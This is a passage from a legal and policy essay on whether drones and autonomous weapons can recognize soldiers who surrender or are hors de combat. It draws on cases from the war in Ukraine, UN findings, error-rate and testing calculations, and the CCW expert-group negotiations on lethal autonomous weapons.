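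1. The soldier contacts the project on the messaging app Telegram, which sends instructions and, if necessary, the coordinates of a meeting point.
2. After the project confirms the arrangement, the soldier goes to the meeting point at the agreed time. Punctuality matters because the drone can't fly for long.
3. When the drone comes into view, the soldier must "make eye contact with it" and raise both arms out to the sides and up.
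4. The operator replies by moving the drone up and down a few metres, then flies it at walking pace toward the nearest Ukrainian troops.
5. The soldier follows. If the battery runs low, the drone returns to base, and the soldier has to stay put, wait for another one and greet it in the same way.
6. On reaching the Ukrainians, the soldier lies face down for a search. Business Insider describes three men doing this at the end of the video, after arriving with their arms raised.

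Eye contact probably helps the operator recognize surrender, even when the operator cannot make out the soldier's eyes. A face turned up toward the camera suggests that the soldier has seen the drone and is signalling to it, whereas someone stretching or waving to a comrade would usually be looking elsewhere.

Articles of War's *The “I Want to Live” Project and Technologically-Enabled Surrender* (2023) explains that soldiers who have contacted the project to arrange a surrender and then rejoined their unit are still lawful targets. They clearly express an intention to surrender only when they meet the drone, put down their weapons and follow it, so another Ukrainian unit could lawfully attack them on the way to the meeting point.

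If a drone leaves because its battery is low, soldiers who have surrendered to it may be left waiting in the open, and its operator is the only one who knows they are protected. Two military lawyers, writing in Articles of War about surrendering to drones, asked how the operator's unit would tell other Ukrainian forces not to attack them. Human pilots nearby might get a radio message. An autonomous weapon launched earlier would need a working data link to receive the same information, or it would have to recognize on its own that the soldiers were protected.

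It is hard to tell how many soldiers have used the procedure. By January 2023 the project had received several thousand contacts, some from soldiers who only wanted to know how to surrender if they needed to later. A month later Articles of War cited a Ukrainian defence ministry figure of 1.2 million inquiries, which presumably counts something much broader. The ministry had by then publicly confirmed at least one surrender through the project. DroneXL, a trade site, later wrote that the hotline had arranged more than 4,000 surrenders by drone, but gave no source. That looks high beside the figure in UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian drone units forced over 100 Russian soldiers to surrender this winter*, since UNITED24 is a Ukrainian government outlet with good reason to publicize a larger number. The 4,000 may include people who used the hotline and then surrendered without a drone.

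Less is known about failures. Russia blocked the project's phone numbers and threatened to punish soldiers who called. Russian forces may also shoot at their own soldiers as they go to surrender. In February 2026, according to DroneXL, two Russians surrendered to Ukraine's 158th Mechanized Brigade, which then broadcast their voices from a drone with a loudspeaker. Three more came out of hiding, and Russian forces opened fire on the surrendering men. Lieutenant Colonel Petro Horbatenko, chief of staff of Ukraine's Third Army Corps, alleged in NV's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026) that Russian forces try to kill their own soldiers when they see them surrendering. Both accounts come from the Ukrainian side. None of these sources reports how many soldiers set out to meet a drone but never reached Ukrainian lines.

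If the danger is real, it makes surrender harder to recognize. The law protects a soldier who surrenders clearly, but a signal that is clearly visible from a Ukrainian drone may also be clearly visible from a Russian one. A frightened soldier might keep both arms low until the last moment, or crawl toward the enemy instead of standing up. Training data from volunteers who raise their arms in an open field would include few examples of this behavior.

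### Surrenders that nobody had arranged

On 9 May 2023, Ukrainian drones were dropping small explosives on Ruslan Anitin, a Russian conscript trapped in a trench, when he began signalling to one of the drones. The video went to a control centre of the 92nd Mechanized Brigade, where Colonel Pavlo Fedosenko gave the order "Try to take him alive", according to DroneXL's *Drones of Mercy* (2023). Humans made both the decision to target Anitin and the decision to stop.

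Boing Boing's *Amazing video of Russian soldier surrendering to drone in Ukraine* (2023) describes what is probably the same surrender, though it places the trench in Bakhmut and DroneXL places it in Kupiansk. The soldier made a pleading motion and seemed to offer to tear the insignia from his shoulder. The drone dropped a package containing written instructions to surrender and follow it. He pointed to himself and shook his head, but eventually followed the drone across the battlefield to safety.

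These gestures were not the standard signs of surrender, and a head shake in reply to an invitation to surrender could easily look like a refusal. The Ukrainians could send a message and keep watching the response, so they did not have to judge from a single gesture. Cases like this are why Sparrow requires a machine to recognize signs that nobody listed in advance. A current vision-language model might interpret the whole exchange correctly, but the published tests of drone images provide little evidence of whether it would.

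In another video, which Kyiv Post could not verify, a Russian soldier throws pieces of metal from a wrecked infantry vehicle at a drone flown by Ukraine's 79th Brigade. He eventually raises his hands and walks toward the Ukrainian positions. His earlier resistance would not have prevented him from surrendering. A system that classified him as hostile when he threw the metal would have had to change that classification within moments, as the pilot did.

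Pilots have a practical reason to be patient, because Ukraine can exchange live Russian prisoners for its own soldiers. UNITED24 Media quotes a speaker who calls each prisoner "an opportunity to bring our defenders home". A loitering munition sent to explode on its target will not wait for this reason unless its designers program it to.

### The dugout near Kharkiv

In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers in Kharkiv Oblast had surrendered to its drones and ground robots. The brigade called this the first battlefield surrender to robotic platforms (Euromaidan Press, *First battlefield capitulation to robots*). The brigade released a video on 9 July but did not say when the operation took place, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian assault brigade captures Russian troops using only drones and robots* (2025).

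The attack began when a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by watching its camera feed, struck the entrance of a dugout. A ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines then exploded there. As a second robot approached, two survivors put out a cardboard sign that read "We want to surrender". Trench Art's *An All-Robot Ukrainian Assault Team Terrorized Russian Troops Into Surrendering* reports that they threw it out of the dugout, while DroneXL reports that they held it up. Another drone led them to Ukrainian infantry, who entered the position only after the surrender. Human operators chose the dugout as the target and held back the second robot.

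The cardboard sign was a good solution because the cameras outside could not see into the dugout, and two people who walked out with their hands up might have met the second robot at the entrance. Written words are also much less ambiguous than a gesture. But a recognizer that only estimated poses would have missed the message, and one that could read would still have needed to connect it to people it couldn't see. It is unclear from the accounts whether anyone else in the dugout was alive but wounded. If someone was, they could not have put out a sign, and the second robot might have exploded before its camera found them.

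A later case involved a robot with a gun instead of explosives. The manufacturer, DevDroid, says the same brigade used a Droid TW-7.62 near Lyman in late January to force three Russian soldiers to surrender. UNITED24 Media reports that no Ukrainian soldier came under direct fire. An armed robot can hold fire and keep watching as long as it survives, but an explosive robot can do so only until its operator detonates it.

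### Operation Vivaldi

Ukraine says it captured more than 250 Russian soldiers in September 2026 during the third phase of Operation Vivaldi, an offensive in northern Donetsk Oblast. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, describe extensive use of robots. The corps commander, Andrii Biletskyi, said Ukrainian forces dropped some robots armed with heavy guns more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines. Operators in command centres deep inside Ukrainian-held territory controlled the robots, so people chose the targets.

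Some headlines overstate the link between the robots and the prisoners. Horbatenko told NV that the Russians gave up because they were surrounded, exhausted and without food or water. Whole units surrendered in an organized way with their officers, apparently on their commanders' orders. He did not say that they surrendered to robots. The corps' video shows dozens of prisoners walking through a forest in single file, guarded by Ukrainian soldiers. Kottasová and Vlasova reported that CNN could not verify the video or the Ukrainian claims, though Russian military bloggers were also complaining about the surrenders.

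The robots may well have helped to surround the Russians. But a mass surrender on officers' orders, like the main one at Goose Green, requires much less interpretation than two people hidden in a dugout. Reuters published a report on NC13, the corps' specialist ground-robot unit, in mid-September 2026, before Ukraine announced the captures. In The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, NC13's deputy commander says at least two prisoners had surrendered to the unit's robots. DroneXL credits NC13 with the Kharkiv operation, so these may be the same two men.

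The Reuters report also shows a limit of human control, which is that remote operators can recognize surrender only from what the robot's camera sends them. Operators watching a black-and-white video feed sprayed a tree line with a robot's machine gun. Someone raising their hands among the trees might be almost invisible on such a screen, especially if the operators were firing at the area rather than at a particular person.

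### Attacks by people who can see their targets

The UN's country team in Ukraine said in 2026 that the UN Human Rights Office had verified 129 cases since February 2022 in which Russian forces executed Ukrainians who were prisoners or otherwise hors de combat (out of the fight). In February 2025, the UN's monitoring mission said it had recorded 79 executions in 24 incidents since the end of August 2024. RFE/RL reported that some of the victims had surrendered and others were unarmed or injured, and that prominent Russians had publicly called for captured soldiers to be executed.

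The two figures show that failing to recognize a surrender is not the only problem, because a soldier who shoots a prisoner usually knows the victim's status and would not decide differently with a better camera. Neither figure is a count of drone attacks, so they do not measure how often drone pilots kill soldiers who have surrendered or can no longer fight.

Videos that appear to show drones dropping explosives on wounded or motionless soldiers have circulated throughout the war. Some of these attacks may be war crimes, but a short clip is often not enough to establish that. The person on the ground may have been firing a minute earlier or may still be able to reach a rifle. The pilot may have seen more than the published clip shows, or may have had a less clear image. To determine whether the pilot failed to recognize that the soldier was incapacitated or recognized it and attacked anyway,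 an investigator would need the full recording and the unit's orders.

The strongest UN findings about drone pilots concern civilians. In May 2025 the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity in Kherson Province through a months-long pattern of drone attacks. The attacks had killed nearly 150 civilians since July 2024, and the commission considered them "planned and organised" (UN Geneva, 2025). The following month, UN Ukraine published a wider count of 207 civilians killed and 1,365 injured by short-range drones. It was particularly concerned because the operators of these drones see their targets in real time.

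The second finding is less definite about motive, and is only that the numbers strongly suggest a failure to distinguish civilians from military targets. That failure could include carelessness or poor video. These are less likely to explain the Kherson finding, because planned and organized attacks are hard to attribute to misperception. If pilots could see that their targets were civilians and attacked anyway, there is little reason to expect them to spare a soldier with raised hands.

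This evidence partly supports the argument that machines might behave better than people. An autonomous weapon that reliably did not fire on protected people could have prevented some of these deaths, if its owner wanted it to. But in an organized campaign, the commanders who order the attacks would also control the target profile. They could leave out the part that recognizes protected people, or switch it off.

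### Ten drones near Bakhmut

The best-known report of an autonomous attack on people in Ukraine concerns a test in about mid-2024 that became public in June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places it near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut. People chose the area, and ten drones in what the report called "Terminator mode" cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard software and attacked without a human choosing whom to strike. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, reports that the drones killed at least two soldiers. If the report is accurate, these were fully autonomous weapons.

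The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it and officially says it does not field systems that select and engage targets without human involvement.

Kokhanovskyy said of the area selected for such an attack: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Taken literally, this describes a weapon that attacks anyone it finds, including people who have raised their hands or are already unconscious. The statement could also be a salesman's exaggeration. Neither account describes what the dead soldiers were doing when the drones struck. With the link cut, no operator would have been watching, and the drones presumably destroyed any recording when they exploded.

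Sending ten drones into one area creates the risk that one will attack a soldier whom another has already incapacitated. Suppose the first drone's explosion knocks a soldier unconscious and the second drone arrives 20 seconds later. The soldier was a lawful target at launch but, once unconscious, is protected. Unless the second drone can recognize the change, or software directs it elsewhere, it will continue toward a person whom the attackers may no longer target. Wood's suggestion of using a single strike would avoid this problem, but it can't be applied to a swarm.

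The Bakhmut test may not have been the first attack of its kind. Articles of War's *The Continuing Autonomous Arms Race* (2025) notes that in 2023 Ukraine claimed to be using drones that hit Russian targets without human oversight. It does not say whether those targets were people or equipment.

In July 2026 a Russian drone guided by experimental software killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a critic of autonomous weapons who argues for a treaty, writes that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. Forensic analysis found no link to a human operator. The drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. The operators had chosen the type of object to attack, and the software was steering toward one. A check for surrender would not have saved the three, who were neither soldiers nor the intended target.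 But the attack weakens the assumption that limiting such weapons to objects keeps people out of danger.

### After the software has locked on

Lock-on software, which takes over after a pilot has picked the target, is a more common form of automation. One Ukrainian pilot quoted in Articles of War said that pilots should use it where technical limitations prevent manual targeting. Russian developers have built similar systems. Estimates cited in the same article suggest that adding AI to FPV drones raised Ukraine's strike rate from 30–50% to around 80%, so both armies have a strong reason to use it.

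The software may guide the drone for the final 500 metres, according to DroneXL. At 25 metres a second, the speed used in earlier examples, that takes 20 seconds. A soldier could drop a rifle and raise both hands in much less time. A pilot who still has video and control can turn the drone away. But pilots often need the software because jamming or terrain is about to cut the link, and once the link is lost, nobody can see the raised hands or cancel the attack. A soldier who surrenders during those 20 seconds is then in much the same danger as one facing an autonomous weapon.

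It is unclear whether any weapon in service checks for surrender or injury before it strikes. None of the accounts of the Bakhmut drones or of lock-on software mentions such a check, when the software picks a target or after it has locked on. This is weak evidence that no weapon has one, since the accounts are short and a manufacturer might keep the feature secret to keep enemies from exploiting it. Kokhanovskyy's remark is somewhat stronger evidence, but only about one system.

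According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of target interception. Lock-on software operates in that stage, so the ban may cover only software that chooses the target, or practice at the front may differ from official policy.

Ukraine might have the footage needed to build a check for surrender and incapacitation. Oleksandr Dmitriev, founder of a non-profit that centralizes video from more than 15,000 drone crews, told Reuters that it had collected two million hours since 2022. Developers use this footage to train software in combat tactics, spotting targets and assessing the effects of weapons. The uses described so far all concern attacking more effectively. But the footage very probably includes surrenders and wounded soldiers, which public datasets seem to lack. Someone would still have to find those moments and decide when each soldier became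 protected.

### Why the videos give a distorted picture

Most public evidence about surrenders to drones comes from videos that the Ukrainian armed forces choose to release. Suppose 400 soldiers tried to surrender to drones, the pilots spared 100, and the army published only those 100 videos. The public record would look the same as if only 100 had tried and all had survived. A pilot who hits someone with raised hands has little reason to post the recording, and a commander may have good reason to delete it.

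Ukraine also wants Russian soldiers to believe that surrender is safe. That gives its forces a reason to treat prisoners well, but also to hide cases where something went wrong. Russia wants its soldiers to believe that surrender is dangerous, so its accusations should be treated with similar caution.

Commercial and political interests also affect these accounts. DevDroid was reporting on its own robot, and Kokhanovskyy makes drones. In a speech for the defence industry, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that unmanned systems alone had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war and that its occupants had surrendered. He did not name the operation, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots*. He may therefore have been describing either a new operation or one that a brigade had already publicized.

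Some failures do become public. Axe (2026) reported in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Russian drones defeated the robots. But losing 28 machines is an ordinary military setback, and admitting it harms an army much less than admitting to killing people who were surrendering.

UN investigators work from a similarly uneven record. For its October 2025 report, the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) examined more than 500 public videos and established the location of 247. Ukraine cooperated with the commission, but Russia left 35 written requests unanswered. The commission also looked into Russian allegations that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilian targets in occupied areas, but could not reach any conclusion because it had no access to the territory, feared for witnesses' safety and got no response from Russia (UN News, 2025). The larger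 number of findings against Russian forces may reflect a real difference in conduct, but the published findings alone can't show how large that difference is.

Courts have added little so far. In a report on killings by Russian forces, Euronews (2026) quoted a Ukrainian prosecutor as saying that only five Russian soldiers had been convicted, two of them in absentia. Investigators often cannot reach the combat zones where the killings took place.

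Autonomous attacks would be even harder to investigate. Small Wars Journal notes that a drone operating without a data link may leave no operator log or video. Wreckage can help. In Zaporizhzhia, it apparently allowed investigators to identify the drone's Nvidia chip and establish that the drone had no link to an operator. But wreckage is much less likely to show whether the person in front of the camera had raised both hands.

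## Turning the duty into a specification that can be tested

A drone that destroys itself leaves little evidence of whom it killed, so most checks on whether an autonomous weapon spares people hors de combat would have to happen before anyone uses it. To run those checks, engineers need a requirement that a weapon can pass or fail. Article 41 does not give them one, because it protects anyone who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as hors de combat, and lawyers still dispute parts of its meaning.

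### Who has to comply

The ICRC places the legal duties on the humans who use a weapon, so a test can only give a commander evidence about what the weapon will probably do. It cannot show that the weapon itself complies with the law. Users may leave technical tasks to machines, but they must judge whether the machines do those tasks well enough.

The timing of this judgement depends on when an attack begins, which is disputed. The ICRC argues that each strike by an autonomous weapon is an attack that begins when a human activates the weapon, because that is the last time a human can assess the strike. It points out that several rules on mines similarly apply from when someone lays the mine.

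Suppose a commander activates a loitering munition at 14:00 to search a ridge for half an hour. At 14:20 a shell knocks a soldier unconscious, and five seconds later the munition selects that soldier as its target. Nobody could have known at 14:00 that this soldier would be hit, but it was easy to foresee that someone on a ridge under shellfire would be wounded. The ICRC expects users to account for all reasonably foreseeable changes before the strike. The commander would therefore have needed good reason before launch to believe that the munition would detect such an injury or was very unlikely to encounter anyone in that condition.

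If the attack began only when the munition selected the soldier, no human would be assessing the attack when it began. The duty to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is protected would also have little effect, because a commander without video would have no way to see that. Under the ICRC's reading, an army cannot reduce its duties by cutting the data link.

Taken literally, the ICRC's requirement that every possible strike be lawful would rule out any autonomous weapon used near enemy soldiers, because every recognizer has some chance of missing a surrender or an incapacitated soldier. The reference to foreseeable changes softens the requirement, but the ICRC doesn't specify how improbable an unlawful strike must be before it no longer counts as foreseeable.

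Governments broadly agree that the weapon owes no duty. The December 2025 draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS, the UN expert group, places obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines". But governments disagree about how much human judgement the law requires. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) describe two readings in a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Under the first, the law regulates only effects, so armies may combine humans and machines however they like if the expected and actual results are lawful. Under the second, the law also requires humans to make certain evaluations.

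Türkiye and Russia have both resisted detailed requirements for human control. Shortly before the expert group adopted its final report in September 2026, Türkiye said that the report's references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia accepts that human control is important for complying with the law, but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. Russia also saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought these weapons could reduce harm, according to *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the United Nations' automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week.

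If the law is concerned only with a weapon's effects, a low measured miss rate could provide most of the justification for using it. If the law also requires human evaluation, that rate would be one factor in a commander's decision. Testing is necessary either way. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that using a weapon would most likely be unlawful if nobody could sufficiently foresee its behaviour and effects.

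### A rule, a classifier or a general instruction

The simplest requirement would be a fixed rule, such as "do not attack anyone who has both wrists above their shoulders and nothing in their hands". Testers can directly check whether a weapon follows it, and lawyers can read it before anyone uses the weapon. But the rule covers only one sign of surrender, so it would still allow a weapon to attack an unconscious soldier, or one who can lift only one arm.

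Designers could add rules for kneeling, white cloth and lying still, but each would need exceptions. If the weapon spared anyone who had been still for 30 seconds, it would spare a sniper and attack a wounded soldier writhing in pain. The ICRC notes that wounded soldiers may gesture incoherently, or move toward the enemy's lines to surrender and get medical care. It doubts that any target profile could cover all such behaviour. Designers would also need rules for when protection ends, including whether a soldier with raised hands loses it by lowering one to hold a wound.

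Instead of writing a list of signs, developers can train a classifier on thousands of labelled examples, from which it learns patterns that separate protected people from unprotected ones. A weapon that uses it might therefore spare a soldier who kneels with a bowed head, even though nobody wrote a rule for that. But the labels then become the specification. If lawyers disagree about whether a soldier shot in the thigh is protected, whoever labels the footage decides the matter for every copy of the weapon, perhaps without noticing the dispute. The classifier may also learn the wrong pattern. For example, if most of the surrenders in its training footage took place in snow, it might treat snow as a sign of surrender and make more mistakes in summer.

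The ICRC argues that using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain amounts to blind firing. This seems too strong if it means that every output must be explainable. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism they don't fully understand, because trials have shown how often the drugs work and do harm. However, a trial supports predictions only about patients like those in the trial, and a classifier's test results likewise apply only to conditions like those tested. The ICRC is also sceptical of relying on probabilities for complex swarms, whose members may interact in ways that nobody planned.

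An army could instead give a vision-language model a general instruction, such as "do not attack anyone whom a reasonable soldier would recognize as out of the fight". Armies tell recruits something similar, and the instruction covers signs that nobody listed. But it restates the legal standard, so testers would still have to decide the right answer in every case. The model might also respond differently if someone reworded the instruction. And a model that identifies a gesture may still not respond sensibly to it, as the SafeGesture experiment showed.

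A workable design would probably combine these methods. A fixed rule could guarantee that the weapon held fire on the standard signs it detected, a classifier or language model could look for others, and the weapon could hold fire when the result was uncertain. The requirement for the whole system might then read:

> Within 100 metres, in daylight and without smoke, the weapon must break off its attack on at least 99% of people whom most of a panel of trained soldiers recognize as hors de combat, if the evidence is visible at least two seconds before impact. In other conditions, it must not attack people.

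The figures are invented, but a requirement of this kind would let testers count failures. The panel's judgment would determine whether a person "should be recognized" as protected. Testers would stage an encounter, show the panel what an attacker could have seen, and record a failure if most of the panel recognized the person as protected but the weapon did not break off the attack.

Writing the requirement this way makes several choices explicit. One is whether the panel sees only the weapon's own video or what a careful soldier at the same distance would have seen. The panel would be calm, so it might recognize more than the law expects of soldiers in battle. Its members will sometimes split six to four, and counting only majority decisions would leave out people whom four soldiers in ten recognized as protected. Under the two-second limit, a drone flying at 25 metres a second would not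 fail the test for hitting someone who surrendered when it was 40 metres away. A weapon that could turn away faster would justify a shorter limit.

### Sparrow's three standards

Sparrow suggests three standards of reliability that a weapon might have to meet: how well humans actually perform, how well we may reasonably expect them to perform, and near perfection. The stricter the standard, the later machines will meet it, if they ever do.

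Actual human performance is a difficult standard to apply because nobody knows how often soldiers miss a surrender. The standard also depends on which humans the weapon replaces. An autonomous drone might do badly compared with an infantry section that can see and hear the enemy, but almost any ability to recognize surrender would be an improvement on an artillery crew firing at a map reference ten kilometres away. An army could make its drone look good by comparing it with artillery, even if it planned to use the drone in place of infantry.

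A weapon could also match or beat soldiers' overall miss rate and still make worse mistakes. Suppose 200 people are hors de combat. Soldiers fail to recognize 16 of them, all hidden by thick smoke. The weapon fails to recognize only ten, but all ten are kneeling in plain view with empty hands. An attentive attacker should have recognized those ten, while the soldiers may not have breached Article 41 at all.

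A standard based on what we may reasonably expect of humans is closer to the wording of Article 41. A soldier who did not bother to look would fail it, but it allows for smoke, darkness and distance. It is probably the best starting point for a legal test, though it fits machines imperfectly. We do not expect people to see body heat in the dark, but it would be odd to excuse a weapon that carries a thermal camera. Fear also partly excuses a soldier who fires too soon, but that excuse does not apply to a machine.

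It is reasonable to demand near perfection because an army has months to test a weapon before using it, whereas a soldier may have a second to decide, and because identical software repeats the same mistake in every copy. But if soldiers missed 10% of surrenders and a machine missed 2%, insisting on 0.1% would keep the machine out of use and could result in more surrendering people being killed. That argument holds only if the machine would replace soldiers in the same attacks. If cheap autonomous drones led an army to attack many more people, more could be killed unlawfully despite the lower miss rate.

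### Error rates in 10,000 encounters

Suppose an autonomous weapon encounters 10,000 enemy soldiers, of whom 200 are hors de combat. If its miss rate is 5%, it attacks 10 of the 200 and spares 190. If its false-alarm rate is 3%, it spares 294 of the 9,800 who are still fighting and attacks the other 9,506.

The same results can look good or bad depending on which accurate figure someone reports. A manufacturer might advertise that 99.9% of the 9,516 people the weapon attacks are lawful targets, but the weapon also attacks one in 20 of the people it must spare. An army might complain that 61% of the people the weapon spares (294 of 484) are still fighting.

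Most recognizers produce a score, such as 0.8 for "probably hors de combat", and designers choose the threshold above which the weapon holds fire. Lowering the threshold spares more people who are hors de combat, but also more who are still lawful targets. The table shows how this trade-off might look if the scores for each group followed bell curves of equal width, set so that a 5% miss rate goes with a 3% false-alarm rate.

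| Miss rate | Protected people attacked, of 200 | False-alarm rate | Fighters spared, of 9,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 0.4% | 36 |
| 10% | 20 | 1.2% | 122 |
| 5% | 10 | 3.0% | 294 |
| 1% | 2 | 11.5% | 1,129 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 17.1% | 1,677 |

Saving each additional protected person requires sparing more fighters. Reducing the misses from 20 to 10 means sparing about 17 more fighters for each protected person saved, and reducing them from two to one means sparing 548 more. An army under attack would be reluctant to accept that. Moving the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, whereas better sensors or training data could reduce both.

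A weapon that can keep tracking the people it spares could use a much lower threshold for holding fire, because mistakenly sparing a fighter might delay the army by only a few seconds.

### Why the law names no acceptable rate

No rate in the table is lawful or unlawful in itself. Article 41 protects each person separately, so sparing 190 people does not excuse an attack on another whom the attacker should have recognized as surrendering or incapacitated. A miss rate also includes people whose surrender or injury no reasonable attacker could have seen.

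The number of people at risk also depends on where the army uses the weapon. A weapon that fails to recognize 5% of protected people would be expected to attack one if it encountered 20. After a heavy bombardment, it might encounter 2,000 wounded soldiers and attack 100 of them.

A commander who knows that a weapon fails to recognize 5% of people hors de combat, and expects it to encounter 200 of them, can foresee that it will attack about 10. The law does not settle how many such attacks a commander may foresee and still activate the weapon. Commanders must weigh expected incidental harm to civilians near a target against the military advantage, but that test does not clearly apply to people whom the weapon itself selects as targets.

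States could agree on a limit for missed surrenders, as they have for mine failures. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires that, of the anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, no more than 10% fail to destroy themselves within 30 days and no more than one in 1,000 still work as a mine after 120 days. It is easy to tell whether a mine has destroyed itself, but a limit on missed surrenders would mean little until states also agreed on the test conditions and on who counted as hors de combat.

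### How many trials would be enough

Suppose an army wants evidence that a weapon misses fewer than 1% of surrenders. It disarms the weapon, stages surrenders with actors and records whether the weapon would have attacked. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 299 trials. A higher miss rate would make a run without misses even less likely. So if the weapon gets through 299 trials without a miss, testers can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate in those conditions is below 1%.

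To estimate how many trials they need without a miss, testers can divide three by the miss rate they want to rule out. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. If one miss occurs, testers can still rule out a rate of 1%, but they need about 470 trials instead of about 300.

A weapon that meets the requirement can also fail such a test by bad luck. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a miss. Even one with a rate of 0.1% would fail about a quarter of the time. If the army repeated the test until the weapon passed, a weapon that doesn't meet the requirement would eventually pass too.

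Testers would also need trials with people who are still fighting. A weapon that never attacked anyone would pass every surrender test, so the specification needs to limit how often the weapon mistakes fighting for surrender, as well as how often it misses a real surrender.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Suppose testers film ten actors 30 times each. If one actor raises their arms in an unusual way, the weapon may miss that actor repeatedly or not at all. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between trials of the same actor, a standard correction treats the 300 trials as about 44 independent ones. Even with no misses, the test would rule out only miss rates above about 7%.

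The trials must also resemble the conditions in which the army will use the weapon. Suppose the weapon misses 0.1% of surrenders in clear air and 10% in smoke. In a test with 290 clear trials and ten smoky ones, it would have about a one in four chance of passing without a miss. If half the surrenders in a real battle took place in smoke, it would miss about 5% of them, five times the 1% rate that the test supposedly ruled out.

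Testing each condition separately would avoid this problem but would take far more trials. Four distances, three levels of light, three levels of smoke and four signs of surrender or injury make 144 combinations, or 43,200 trials at 300 per combination. Simulation could supply many of them cheaply, but simulated people surrender only in ways the programmers thought of.

An enemy also changes the conditions on purpose. The ICRC argues that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, because opponents may hack them, deceive their sensors or cause unforeseen interactions with other weapons. Efforts to deceive sensors might also make a sincere surrender look unusual. If troops covered themselves with foil blankets to hide from thermal cameras, some would surrender still wearing them.

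Test results can also go out of date. If the developers retrain the classifier to fix its errors in smoke, the new version may make mistakes in clear air that the old one did not. The results of the 300 trials strictly apply only to the version tested. The expert group's December 2025 text includes a measure to keep weapons from significantly changing their own mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning in real time. That would help keep the weapon in use close to the one tested.

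A weapon could pass all these trials and still do the wrong thing in battle. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, distinguishes developmental testing from operational testing. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its design requirements, while operational testing checks whether it does what its users need. A weapon might meet a requirement to recognize 99% of raised hands and still attack most of the wounded because the requirement didn't cover them.

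### Legal weapon reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the Protocol to determine, when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

Lawyers reviewing the weapon could ask for the test results. They would want to know how many surrendering or incapacitated people it missed under each condition, who labelled the examples, what the weapon does when it is uncertain, and whether it can still break off an attack after selecting a target. They could then approve the weapon with limits, such as use only against missiles. Approval would not make every later attack lawful, so a commander would still have to assess each attack at its particular place and time.

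The standard for approval is also disputed. Under Schmitt and Thurnher's test, a weapon passes if anyone could ever direct it at lawful targets. A weapon that cannot recognize surrender could therefore pass, since its users could confine it to uncrewed targets. The ICRC holds that users must be able to employ the weapon lawfully in all its normal or expected circumstances. If the same weapon's makers expect it to be used against infantry, the ICRC's test would be much harder to pass, because surrender and injury are ordinary events in infantry combat.

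Under Article 36, each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result. An army that wants a weapon quickly may pressure its own lawyers, and outsiders cannot check whether the trials included anyone lying wounded. The risk of faked surrenders gives governments some reason for secrecy, but they could publish the number of trials, the conditions and the two error rates without revealing exactly what the software looks for.

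### Testing and reliability in the 2026 draft report

The UN expert group's December 2025 text covered both reviews and testing, but only as things states "should" do. It called for tests that include realistic simulations of the weapon's use, and for another review if a modification significantly affected how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. It also called for states to reduce bias in data sets, which would be relevant to a classifier trained on very few surrenders. *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots' March statement to the group, argued that states should negotiate the text into a binding instrument.

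In an undated United Nations transcript, one delegation supported the reference to realistic simulations and said tests must reflect the unpredictability of real combat. This would be hard for surrender, because the unpredictability comes largely from how frightened people behave.

The draft report of July 2026 seems to have been more demanding. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft provided for testing in realistic and variable operational environments and required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable". Testing in varied environments would address one of the main weaknesses of a small trial, since a weapon that does well in clear air may fail in smoke.

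But the word "adequately" leaves the acceptable error rate open, and "reliable" does not specify which error matters. A weapon that found and hit 99% of enemy soldiers might seem reliable to the army using it, even if it also hit everyone who surrendered. To protect people hors de combat, the provision would need to separately address failures to recognize them.

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the chair presenting a revised draft on 3 September. He acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the paragraph's terms as agreed in the law of war, or as having a shared meaning. He kept the paragraph but added clarifications, and changed the wording to require only that the weapon "can be understood", because understanding itself is difficult to ensure. A manufacturer could meet that requirement by supplying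 a good manual, even if the commander never read it.

The group adopted its final report by consensus the next day. The chair presented it to the preparatory meeting and said that its measures for reducing risk rested on a requirement that a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances can be understood. Austria welcomed the consensus but regretted that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

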